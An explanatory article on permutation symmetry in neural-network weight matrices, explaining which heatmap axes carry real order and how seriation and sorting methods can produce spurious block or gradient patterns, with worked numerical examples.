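# Row and column order in weight heatmaps: permutation symmetry, seriation and false structure

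## Why does the order of hidden units in a weight heatmap carry no meaning?

A weight heatmap displays a weight matrix, one of the tables of numbers in an artificial neural network, as a grid of coloured cells, so that a reader can survey thousands of numbers at once. In many weight matrices the order of the rows, the columns or both is arbitrary, and shuffling them changes the picture but not the network. This matters because readers look for signs of organisation in the picture. A block of strong colour might mark a group of units that work together, and a diagonal band might mark an orderly progression through a layer. But programs that draw heatmaps often offer to reorder the rows and columns, so such a pattern may come from the sorting rather than the network.

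### How a layer computes its output

The simplest kind of neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number while the network processes an input. The first layer holds the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last layer holds the output. The units in the layers between them are called hidden units.

The network computes a hidden unit's value in two steps. First, it multiplies each value in the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant called the bias. Second, it applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

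The weight matrix collects all the weights between two layers. Here it has one row per receiving unit and one column per sending unit, so the cell in row 5, column 2 holds the weight from the second sender to the fifth receiver. (Some authors write the matrix the other way round, which turns the heatmap on its side and changes nothing else.) Write W₁ and b₁ for the weights and biases of the hidden layer, W₂ and b₂ for those of the output layer, and σ for the activation function. A network with one hidden layer then computes, from an input x,

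y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

For networks without an output bias, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same formula as a sum with one term per hidden unit. Each term contains that unit's row of incoming weights, its bias and its column of outgoing weights. Reordering the units only reorders the terms, so the output stays the same. The heatmaps still change more than one might expect, as a numerical example shows.

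### Moving a unit together with its weights

The example network has two inputs, three hidden units (A, B and C), one output, ReLU activation and no output bias. The table lists its hidden units in two orders.

| Order | Row | Unit | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Bias | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | A | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Original | 2 | B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
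| Original | 3 | C | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Reordered | 1 | B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Reordered | 2 | C | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Reordered | 3 | A | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A heatmap of the hidden layer would display W₁, the two columns of input weights. Suppose positive weights are red, negative weights are blue, and larger magnitudes are darker. In the original order, neither column has a trend. In the new order, the first column darkens steadily from top to bottom, while the second changes from red to increasingly dark blue. Someone could easily write a caption describing this pattern as the layer shifting from one input to the other.

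Both versions give the same output for the input (1, 2). In the original order, the weighted sums are −1, 4 and 1, ReLU turns them into 0, 4 and 1, and the output is 2·0 + 1·4 − 3·1 = 1. In the new order, the hidden values are 4, 1 and 0, the outgoing weights are 1, −3 and 2, and the output is 1·4 − 3·1 + 2·0 = 1. The outgoing weights have to be reordered along with the rows of W₁ and the biases. If the outgoing weights stayed in their original order, the output would be 2·4 + 1·1 − 3·0 = 9, and the network would compute a different function.

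The general proof needs a permutation matrix, a square table P with a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by P from the left rearranges its rows. The reordering in the table corresponds to the P whose rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The transpose Pᵀ, which is P with rows and columns exchanged, reverses the rearrangement, so PᵀP is the identity matrix and multiplying by it does nothing. Replace W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

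W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂
= W₂Pᵀ σ(P(W₁x + b₁)) + b₂
= W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂
= W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which is the old network. Only the move from the second line to the third relies on anything particular to neural networks. The activation function acts on each unit separately, so shuffling the numbers and then applying σ gives the same result as applying σ and then shuffling.

Reordering hidden units, with their incoming and outgoing weights moved together, leaves the network's function unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, derive this permutation symmetry for any hidden layer of a deep network and credit the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In a matrix between two hidden layers, the rows and columns can be permuted independently. Jacobson (2024), in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, draws this case as grids of coloured squares and comments: "Nothing's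 changed except where we've stored things." The network's inputs and outputs stay in place. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) therefore sets the first and last permutations to the identity in its recap of the symmetry. Some of these fixed axes, such as the pixels of an image, have a meaningful order.

### How many pictures one network has

Three hidden units have 3! = 3·2·1 = 6 possible orders, few enough to draw them all, but the number grows very fast as units are added. In *Understanding and Collapsing Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Sorensen (2020) trained a typical small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden layer has 512! possible orders, about 10¹¹⁶⁶.

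Sorensen proves that the counts multiply when a network has several hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues give about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements for three layers of 512 units, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a widely used image network. They compare these figures with the 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. Even one ordinary layer has too many possible heatmaps for anyone to look through, and any printed heatmap shows only one of them.

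Sorting hidden units by a fixed rule makes a heatmap repeatable, but it does not make neighbouring units related. Sorensen notes that networks have no standard order and proposes sorting units by their weights, much as a list of names is sorted alphabetically. Two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units would then produce the same heatmap. The rule did much less for networks that started from different random weights. Among 1,000 of them, no two matched after sorting, and the mean distance between their first weight matrices fell only from 82.90 to 82.66. The rule places units side by side because of how it compares their weights, just as an alphabetical list places Adams beside Adamson because of their spelling.

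### Why training does not sort the units

This freedom matters more because similar units in an ordinary fully connected layer do not tend to end up side by side, which is a result of how training begins.

Before training, software fills the weight matrices with random numbers, usually independent draws from one distribution, so no position in the layer is special. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* that this remains true after training. A set of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same probability. If the hidden units, each taken with all its weights, are exchangeable before training, and if every permutation of them leaves the network's function unchanged, they are still exchangeable after training.

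The proof compares two training runs on the same data in the same sequence, where the second starts from a copy of the first run's weights with the hidden units shuffled. Both networks compute the same function, so they make the same errors, and each training step changes a unit in the second network exactly as it changes that unit in the first. The second network therefore remains a shuffled copy of the first throughout training. Since the shuffled starting weights were as probable as the original ones, the shuffled final weights are as probable as the original final weights. Yi and colleagues give this proof for simple gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, and state that it generalises easily to other training algorithms. The proof also covers starting schemes that constrain the random weights, such as by requiring orthogonality, as long as the scheme treats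 all units alike.

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) reach the same conclusion in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* by studying the probability distribution of the weights that training produces. They find that every ordering of the hidden units is equally probable. In their smallest example, they trained networks with two hidden units, collected 10,000 sets of final weights and plotted the two output weights against each other. The main cluster of solutions appeared twice, as mirror images, once for each order of the two units.

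Exchangeable quantities can still depend on each other heavily, and a trained layer may well contain near-duplicates or whole families of similar units, but their storage positions carry no information about which units are alike. Suppose that two units in a layer of 512 are near-duplicates. If every order is equally probable, the chance that they occupy neighbouring rows is 1 in 256. For a family of ten similar units, the chance that all ten sit together in one unbroken block is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷. If a heatmap of such a layer shows a clean block of ten similar rows, the likely explanation is that someone sorted the rows before drawing it, or that the network's design treats some positions differently from others and the theorem does not apply.

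### What survives a change of order

Reordering the hidden units moves each unit's row without changing the weights in it. Unit A has a weight of 3 from input 1 and −2 from input 2 whether its row comes first or last, so those weights tell a reader something about A. Ainsworth and colleagues rely on this when they compare two separately trained networks. Comparing the seventh row of one with the seventh row of the other would be pointless, so they search for a permutation that pairs up similar units, and one of their methods does this from the weights alone.

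Reordering the hidden units can change which ones are adjacent, so any pattern that depends on position reflects the order as well as the network. Examples include a block in the top left corner, a block with an unbroken outline, colours that deepen from left to right across columns of hidden units, and strong weights near the diagonal. A claim that "units 200 to 240" share a strong input may identify a real set of units, but their consecutive numbering reflects only how they are stored.

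The network's function alone does not determine the colours within a row, for a reason separate from order. Theiss and colleagues list further changes to the weights that preserve the function. One applies to every ReLU unit and multiplies all its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, doubling A's incoming weights to 6 and −4 and halving its outgoing weight to 1 makes the row darker but leaves the function unchanged. For networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* describes similar sign flips, which would swap red and blue along a row. A row's values therefore describe the unit as this particular network stores it, and reordering never changes them.

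Seriation means choosing a linear order for the rows or columns of a table that optimises a stated criterion, usually that similar items lie next to each other. Archaeologists have long used it. The tables usually start out in alphabetical or administrative order, according to *MHeatmap* (2026), and that order is as meaningless as the order of hidden units. Hahsler (2017), *An Experimental Comparison of Seriation Methods For One-Mode Two-Way Data*, uses a table of how often nine judges of the United States Supreme Court disagreed with one another. In alphabetical order, the table has little visible structure. After seriation, the judges run from the most liberal to the most conservative, and two dark blocks mark the two camps.

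That result is convincing partly because readers already know something about the judges. They have no such knowledge of hidden units to check the order against, and a tidy appearance is a poor substitute for that check. Liiv (2008), in *Pattern Discovery Using Seriation and Matrix Reordering*, arranged one table of eight objects by hand and with two algorithms. The three results differed, and he judged all of them relatively good.

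A seriation artefact is a visible pattern produced by the choice of order and not by structure that distinguishes the matrix from noise. The pair of opposite gradients in the three-unit network above may be one. Any three numbers can be sorted, so some order was certain to produce a gradient in the first column. With that column sorted, three random numbers in the second will also rise or fall steadily in two of their six possible arrangements. Sorting a table of pure noise that size would therefore produce a gradient in both columns one time in three.

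## Which axes of a weight matrix do have a real order?

Many heatmaps have an axis that refers to something outside the hidden layers, such as the pixels of an image or the hours of a day, and a pattern along such an axis may be real. An axis has fixed labels if swapping two of its positions changes what the network computes. It also has a real order if neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring things. A pixel axis has both properties, while a class axis usually has fixed labels but no real order.

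### Pixels, time steps and class labels

In the first weight matrix of a fully connected image network, each column holds the weights from one pixel. Swapping two columns without swapping the matching pixels would make the network multiply each pixel's brightness by the other pixel's weights. Neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene, so a patch of similar weights can mark a region of the image that a hidden unit responds to.

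A flat heatmap obscures this order. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a row of 784 numbers, with vertical neighbours 28 columns apart. The border pixels are almost always blank, and weights from a blank pixel receive no gradient, so the border weights stay close to their random starting values while the others change. The heatmap can then show stripes that repeat every 28 columns. Reshaping each row into a 28-by-28 grid shows that these stripes are the border of the image.

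Columns have a real order when each one corresponds to a time step. In a network that forecasts temperature from the last 24 hourly readings, weights that grow steadily towards the latest hour may well mean that recent readings affect the forecast more. A recurrent network takes in one reading at a time and reuses the same matrices at every step, so none of its weight axes represents time.

Each row of a classifier's last matrix corresponds to a class label. In a digit classifier, swapping the rows for 3 and 8, along with their biases, would make the network label a picture of a 3 as an 8. But the rows follow counting order, and a 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 4. A block across rows 3 to 5 is therefore no better evidence of structure than a block across classes listed alphabetically. Row order is meaningful when the classes themselves are ordered, as star ratings are.

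### Convolution kernels

A convolutional network applies a small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. The results form a channel, which plays the role of a hidden unit. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four axes: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel.

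The two position axes of a convolution kernel have a real order. The kernel's left column multiplies whatever lies to the left of its centre, so mirroring the kernel would change the function. Channels between hidden layers have no order. Permuting them leaves the function unchanged, provided that each kernel moves as a whole and the next layer's input channels move to match. The first layer's input channels are red, green and blue, so researchers can display its kernels directly as small colour pictures.

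In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov and colleagues documented a pattern along the vertical axis of convolutional kernels. They reduced each kernel's input channels to three summary factors, displayed as red, green and blue. In the last convolutional layer of three common networks (InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19), the kernels showed horizontal stripes so uniform that the researchers first suspected a bug. When they trained a simplified network on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes came out vertical, which a storage error or numerical fault would not explain.

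Petrov and colleagues argue that the stripes preserve information about height in the image, which the network would otherwise lose when it pools each channel over all positions. The evidence for this is good but less clear-cut. Removing the final pooling step eliminated the stripes in the simplified network, but its last layer then needed 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. The same change also eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19. Petrov and colleagues also sorted the kernels by similarity for display, which affected which kernels appeared side by side but could not have created the stripes within them.

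### Independent and joint permutation

A matrix W between two different hidden layers has two free axes. If P₁ reorders the sending units and P₂ reorders the receiving units, the matrix becomes

P₂WP₁ᵀ.

The rows and columns are permuted independently, because P₁ and P₂ are unrelated. No cell's position is special, and the diagonal is just the set of cells whose arbitrarily assigned row and column numbers happen to match.

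A recurrent weight matrix connects a layer to itself. The network computes its next hidden values as σ(Wh + Ux + b), where h holds the current hidden values, x the input, and U the input weights. The rows and the columns of W now refer to the same units, so one P has to serve for both:

PWPᵀ.

The input weights become PU, the bias becomes Pb, and the starting values and the columns of any later matrix follow the same reordering. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (Hirst and Ramgoolam, 2025) expresses this joint permutation cell by cell, replacing the weight at (i, j) with the one at (σ(i), σ(j)), where σ is the reordering.

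In a recurrent layer of two units with the weight rows (5, 1) and (0, 2), swapping the units gives the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The 5 and the 2 change places but stay on the diagonal, because they are each unit's connection to itself. A reader may therefore interpret a strong diagonal in a recurrent matrix, and may compare the cell (i, j) with (j, i), which holds the connection in the opposite direction. A band next to the diagonal or a triangle still depends on how the units are numbered. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Weight-Tied Recurrent Computation* (Song, 2025) measures the extent to which information flows in one direction through such a layer. The stored order is useless for this, so the measure uses the order of hidden units that leaves the least weight below the diagonal.

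### Units, heads and values in a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which runs through the whole model. Attention layers move information between tokens, feed-forward layers process each token separately, and both add their results to the stream.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classify the allowed changes of basis by the operation between two matrices. An activation function such as GELU, which acts on each number separately, allows only permutations. A normalisation that depends only on a vector's Euclidean norm allows rotations as well. If only linear operations separate the matrices, any invertible change of basis is allowed.

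Feed-forward units can be permuted like the hidden units of any ordinary network, and row 40 of the incoming matrix belongs to the same unit as column 40 of the outgoing one. This link is visible in trained weights. Ding (2026), in *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields*, measured the typical size of the weights in each row and column of twelve small language models. Part-way through training, the sizes of the units' incoming rows and outgoing columns had a median correlation of 0.93. Pairing the rows with columns from the next layer reduced the correlation to chance level.

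An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares one token's query with other tokens' keys, turns the scores into proportions, and averages the values in those proportions. An output matrix then maps the average back to the residual stream. The layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so their order is arbitrary, but each head's query, key, value and output weights have to move together. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, express this as a permutation of blocks. Twelve heads can be ordered in 12!, or about 479 million, ways.

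Some models restrict head reordering further. *GaugeQuant* (2026) explains that in grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key and value head. Query heads can be reordered only within their group, though whole groups can also be reordered. For eight query heads in two groups of four, that leaves 2·4!·4! = 1,152 orders out of 8! = 40,320.

The value dimensions inside a head can be mixed by any invertible matrix, not just reordered. The head only averages over tokens between applying the value matrix V and the output matrix O, and multiplying the values by a matrix before averaging gives the same result as multiplying afterward. Replacing V by MV and O by OM⁻¹ therefore leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible M. Suppose a head has two value dimensions, and the rows of V are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which form a diagonal. Replacing these rows with their sum (2, 2) and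 difference (2, −2), and the two columns of O with half their sum and half their difference, removes the diagonal without changing the head's output. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output identifies only the product of the value and output matrices.

### Queries and keys under rotary position encoding

Queries and keys would have the same freedom if a head only multiplied them together, because a compensating change in the key matrix would cancel a change of basis in the query matrix. But attention also has to account for token positions. Older models add position information to the input, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method, sinusoidal encoding, preserves this freedom.

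Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which works differently. It groups the query and key dimensions of a head into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own fixed speed of rotation, its frequency. In a head of 64 dimensions with the usual settings, the fastest of the 32 pairs completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 47,000. If q and k are a query and a key at positions m and n, and R stands for the rotation, their score is

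(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk,

which depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions.

The rotation now sits between the query and key matrices. A change of basis cancels only if it commutes with the rotation at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that, for all but exceptional weights, the only qualifying changes inside the query and key matrices rotate and rescale each pair of rows separately. For a 64-dimensional head, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 64² = 4,096. Swapping the two rows of a pair is allowed only if one of them also changes sign. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that there is more freedom if several pairs have the same frequency, because a change of basis can then mix them.

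The query and key rows of a head therefore have a real order, from fast to slow rotation. All heads normally use the same list of frequencies. If training enlarges the weights at one frequency in many heads, a heatmap with the heads stacked vertically will show horizontal stripes that repeat once per head. Programs store the two rows of a pair either next to each other or half a head apart, so one frequency can produce one thick stripe per head or two thin ones.

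### Evidence for the rotary stripes

Several studies of trained models pointed to such stripes before anyone tested the cause in the weights. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports extremely large values in the queries and keys of models such as Llama and Gemma, at similar positions in different heads. The pattern was absent from the value vectors, and from GPT-2 and OPT, which don't use rotary encoding. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) locates such outliers mostly at frequencies too slow to complete a full circle. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) likewise reports that the queries and keys of a model with 253 million parameters use only a few frequencies, and not the highest.

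These results concern the queries and keys a model computes from a text, whereas a weight heatmap shows the weight matrices used to compute them. Llama and GPT-2 also differ in much more than their position encoding.

Ding's experiment closes both gaps, though only in models of 70 million parameters. Ding trained pairs of models with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and changed only which rows received which frequency. The large rows moved with the frequencies instead of staying at fixed positions in the matrix. In the pair that Ding shows in detail, the profiles of row growth in the two models correlated at 0.98 for both queries and keys when matched by frequency, but at only 0.01 and 0.06 when matched by row number. All three pairs showed the effect in all six layers, while the value matrices, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no consistent effect.

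In another series of models, the profiles were similar at all three sizes (70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. These models rotate only 16 of the 64 dimensions in each head, which makes eight pairs, numbered 0 to 7 from fastest to slowest rotation. Every profile peaked at pair 5.

Ding also trained one model without any position encoding. Its query and key rows still differed widely in size, but the differences followed the heads instead. Stripes therefore suggest rotary encoding only if they line up with its frequencies. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) proposes that some distances between tokens become useful for prediction early in training, and that the rows at the matching frequencies then receive most of the corrections and grow fastest.

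The brightness of a single row is still a poor guide, because rotating a pair can shift size from one of its rows to the other, and rescaling can shift it from the query matrix to the key matrix. Ding therefore looks at the combined size of each pair and the product of its query and key sizes, which neither change affects.

### The residual stream

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so all layers must number the stream's coordinates in the same way. Moving coordinate 5 to position 9 requires the same move in the token embeddings, the columns of every matrix that reads the stream, the rows of every matrix that writes to it, and the parameters of the normalisation layers. Channels in convolutional networks are similarly constrained where skip connections add one layer's channels to another's.

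The numbering is still arbitrary, so column 5's position next to column 6 has no meaning. But the numbering is the same everywhere, so if column 5 stands out in the query matrices of ten layers, a reader can say that all ten columns read the same coordinate.

With some types of normalisation, the stream's coordinates can be rotated as well as reordered. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Li and Shen first move the gains into the matrices that follow. Rotating the entire stream, with matching changes to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, then leaves the model's function unchanged. The same is true of LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, once the model has been rewritten to keep the stream centred on zero. A coordinate that stands out in the stored weights could therefore be spread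 over hundreds of coordinates in an equivalent model.

### Storage boundaries

Software often packs several matrices into one array, and this layout creates edges in a heatmap of the array. The smallest GPT-2 model stores each layer's query, key and value weights together. Drawn with one row per receiving unit, the array has 3·768 = 2,304 rows, and the picture may change abruptly at rows 768 and 1,536. Training can cause the differences between the blocks. In Ding's small models, row sizes in the query and key matrices grew more uneven throughout training, while those in the value matrices were most uneven early on and then evened out. But the blocks have straight edges because a programmer put the matrices one after another, and a different layout would rearrange them.

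Each third of the GPT-2 array consists of 12 heads with 64 rows each. A block of 64 rows that looks different from its neighbours may show a real difference between heads. It does not show that 64 similar units were grouped together by training, since the architecture assigns them to one head beforehand. Other programs store the query, key and value rows of one head together, followed by those of the next, which produces a pattern that repeats every 192 rows.

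Song's recurrent networks contain another such boundary. One array holds the weights of all units, ordered as outputs, hidden units, then inputs. An ordinary layered network written into this array would appear as rectangular blocks above the diagonal. Song found no such blocks after training and pruning, but the boundaries between the three kinds of unit exist before training.

Calculating the storage boundaries from a model's head size and layer width is easy and worth doing before interpreting a block in the heatmap. If the block's edges fall on those boundaries, the layout already explains its outline.

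### Axis by axis

The relabellings in this table include the matching changes in connected matrices.

| Axis | Relabelling that preserves the function | What position may tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | None | Place in the image, after folding the row into a grid |
| Time steps in an input window | None | Earlier or later |
| Class labels | None | Which class; closeness only if the classes have an order |
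| Spatial offsets in a kernel | None | Direction and distance from the kernel's centre |
| Convolution channels between hidden layers | Any permutation of whole channels | Nothing |
| Hidden units between two layers, including feed-forward units in a transformer | Independent permutation, P₂WP₁ᵀ | Which row and column belong to the same unit in adjacent matrices |
| Hidden units in a recurrent layer | Joint permutation, PWPᵀ | Self-connections on the diagonal; opposite directions in mirrored cells |
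| Attention heads | Permutation of whole heads, within the limits of any shared keys and values | Which rows belong to one head |
| Value dimensions in a head | Any invertible change of basis | Nothing about a single dimension |
| Query and key dimensions without rotary encoding | Any invertible change of basis | Nothing about a single dimension |
| Query and key dimensions with rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | The frequency of the pair |
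| Residual stream | One permutation for the whole model; one rotation under RMSNorm with the gains moved out | The same coordinate in different layers |

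## How do sorting and seriation methods choose an order?

When an axis of a weight matrix has no inherent order, the program that draws the heatmap has to supply one. Most methods combine a criterion, which scores every possible order, with a search procedure, which looks for an order that scores well. Behrisch, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Matrix Reordering Methods for Table and Network Visualization*, divide 35 implementations into six families and report that the field has no agreed criterion. The analyst or a software default therefore sets the criterion, and different criteria can produce different patterns from the same numbers.

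### From grave goods to gene expression

*The History of the Cluster Heat Map* (Wilkinson and Friendly, 2009) describes shaded and sorted tables that are more than a century old. In 1873 Loua published a hand-coloured table of social statistics for the 20 districts of Paris. In 1899 Petrie rearranged a table of ancient objects and their attributes so that the largest values lay near the main diagonal, to recover the order in which the objects were made.

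Archaeologists apply the same reasoning to graves. A type of brooch comes into fashion and goes out again, so graves that share many types probably date from about the same time. Concas, Fenu and Rodriguez (2017), in *PQser*, point out that a sequence built this way works equally well forwards and backwards. Only outside evidence can show which end is older. Almost every method below also leaves the direction undetermined.

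In a 1909 paper on Neanderthals, Czekanowski shaded a reordered table, and groups appeared as dark blocks along the diagonal. In 1967 Bertin devoted a chapter to what he called the reorderable matrix, and sorted his examples by hand. Hartigan introduced a computer program for finding blocks in 1974, and Wilkinson published the first heatmap with cluster trees along both margins in 1994. Four years later Eisen and colleagues described a program that drew such heatmaps for gene expression data. By July 2008 their article was the third most cited in *PNAS*, and the cluster heatmap had become one of the most common graphics in biology.

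### Sorting by a row statistic

The simplest methods compute one number for each row and sort by it. Brinton did this in 1914 with a table that ranked the American states on ten measures of education.

*Coloring the Black Box* (2019) applies the idea to a network that recognises handwritten digits, sorting the hidden units by preferred digit. This necessarily places units with the same preferred digit side by side. The units are also divided roughly evenly among the ten digits, which is more informative because it holds in any order.

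A recurrent layer of six units, numbered by storage position, can illustrate sorting by the mean and the other methods. Its weights are all non-negative and the same in both directions, so the weight between two units can also serve as a measure of their similarity. Real layers rarely meet these conditions.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
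| **2** | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| **4** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| **5** | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 23 |
| **6** | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 22 |

Units 1, 4 and 6 form one group, and units 2, 3 and 5 form another. Weights between different units in the same group range from 3 to 8. The only connection between the groups is a weight of 1 between units 2 and 6. Rows and columns take the same order, as in any recurrent layer, so the 9s stay on the diagonal.

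Sorting by row mean, largest first, gives the order 1, 5, 6, 2, 4, 3:

| Unit | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| **6** | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

The two groups alternate, so the heatmap looks like a checkerboard that fades towards the bottom right. A row's mean reflects how large its weights are but not which units they connect to, so two rows with similar means end up next to each other even if they have nothing else in common.

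### Hierarchical clustering

Clustering compares whole rows. The usual procedure starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The analyst has to choose a measure of distance between rows and a linkage rule, which extends that measure to clusters. Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members, complete linkage as the distance between their most distant members, and average linkage as the mean distance over all pairs. Ward's linkage merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters.

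With average linkage, the six units merge as follows:

1. Units 1 and 6 merge at a similarity of 8, and so do units 2 and 5.
2. Unit 4 joins units 1 and 6 at (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5.
3. Unit 3 joins units 2 and 5 at (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5.
4. The two groups merge last, at 1/9, because only one of the nine pairs between them has a non-zero weight.

The result is a tree, which does not fix a single order because each merge joins two branches and either can go first. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 merges, so it permits 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaf orders. That is 32 of the 720 possible orders for six units, and about 7 × 10¹⁵³ orders for a hidden layer of 512 units.

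One of the 32 permitted orders is 6, 1, 4, 3, 5, 2:

| Unit | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

The groups now form two clear blocks, as they would in any of the 32 orders. But units 6 and 2, the only connected pair from different groups, are at opposite ends. Units 4 and 3 are next to each other where the blocks meet, even though the weight between them is 0, so a reader who assumes that neighbouring rows are related would be wrong about this pair.

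Software therefore needs another rule to order the leaves. Gruvaeus and Wainer proposed a greedy one in 1972. Optimal leaf ordering, a later method, finds the permitted order with the smallest total distance between adjacent leaves. It works up the tree from the bottom. For each branch, it stores the best internal order for every possible pair of end leaves, then uses these results to order the next larger branch. If the distance between two units is 9 minus their weight, the order above has a total of 1 + 2 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 16. The best permitted order is 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, which has a total of 15 and puts units 6 and 2 next to each other.

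### The shortest path through the units

Optimal leaf ordering minimises the total distance between neighbours only among orders consistent with the tree. Without the tree, the task becomes a version of the travelling-salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Here the cities are rows and the distances are dissimilarities. The route does not return to its start, because a heatmap has a first and a last row.

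In the example, the order 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 again gives the shortest path among all 720 orders. No path can be shorter than 15, because a path can use at most two of the three weights within each group and must cross between the groups at least once.

*Visualizing Neural Networks in the Traveling Salesman Problem* describes a small network with 8 inputs and 32 hidden units. The heatmap of the weights between them seemed to have some structure but was hard to understand. After a travelling-salesman solver reordered the hidden units so that similar ones were adjacent, the heatmap showed two halves of the layer that differed in which inputs they used.

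The unsorted heatmap also shows which inputs each unit uses, but the solver's ordering creates the two solid halves. If the units varied smoothly between two extremes, the solver would still place the extremes far apart, and the heatmap could look much the same at first glance.

Finding the shortest path takes much longer as the layer grows. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) arranges the activations of a network's units in a matrix, with one row per unit and one column per class, and seeks the row order with the greatest total similarity between neighbouring rows. The Held-Karp algorithm solves this exactly by storing the best path through every subset of units for each possible last unit. This takes on the order of 2ⁿn² steps for n units, which is about 400 million for 20 units and more than 10¹⁵⁹ for 512. The groups in that study could contain hundreds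 of units, so running the algorithm on them directly would have taken far too long.

An exhaustive search would have to try n! orders for a joint permutation, or n!·m! if the n rows and m columns move separately. No known algorithm solves every travelling-salesman problem in polynomial time. Most programs use heuristics, which find a good order quickly but cannot guarantee the best one.

### What exact models can solve

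Blanco, Marín and Puerto (2025), in *Exact Matrix Seriation through Mathematical Optimization*, show the current limits of methods that guarantee an optimal order. They study criteria that compare each heatmap cell with its neighbours. Stress adds up the differences between neighbouring cells, so a low total means a smooth picture. The measure of effectiveness adds up the products of neighbouring cells, so a high total means large numbers are close together.

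The difficulty of finding the best order depends mostly on which cells count as neighbours. If only the four cells that share a side count, the penalty for placing row 3 next to row 8 is a sum over all columns, so it does not depend on the column order. The problem then splits into one shortest path for the rows and another for the columns. If the four diagonal neighbours count as well, the penalty for placing two rows together depends on which columns are adjacent, and the two paths have to be solved jointly.

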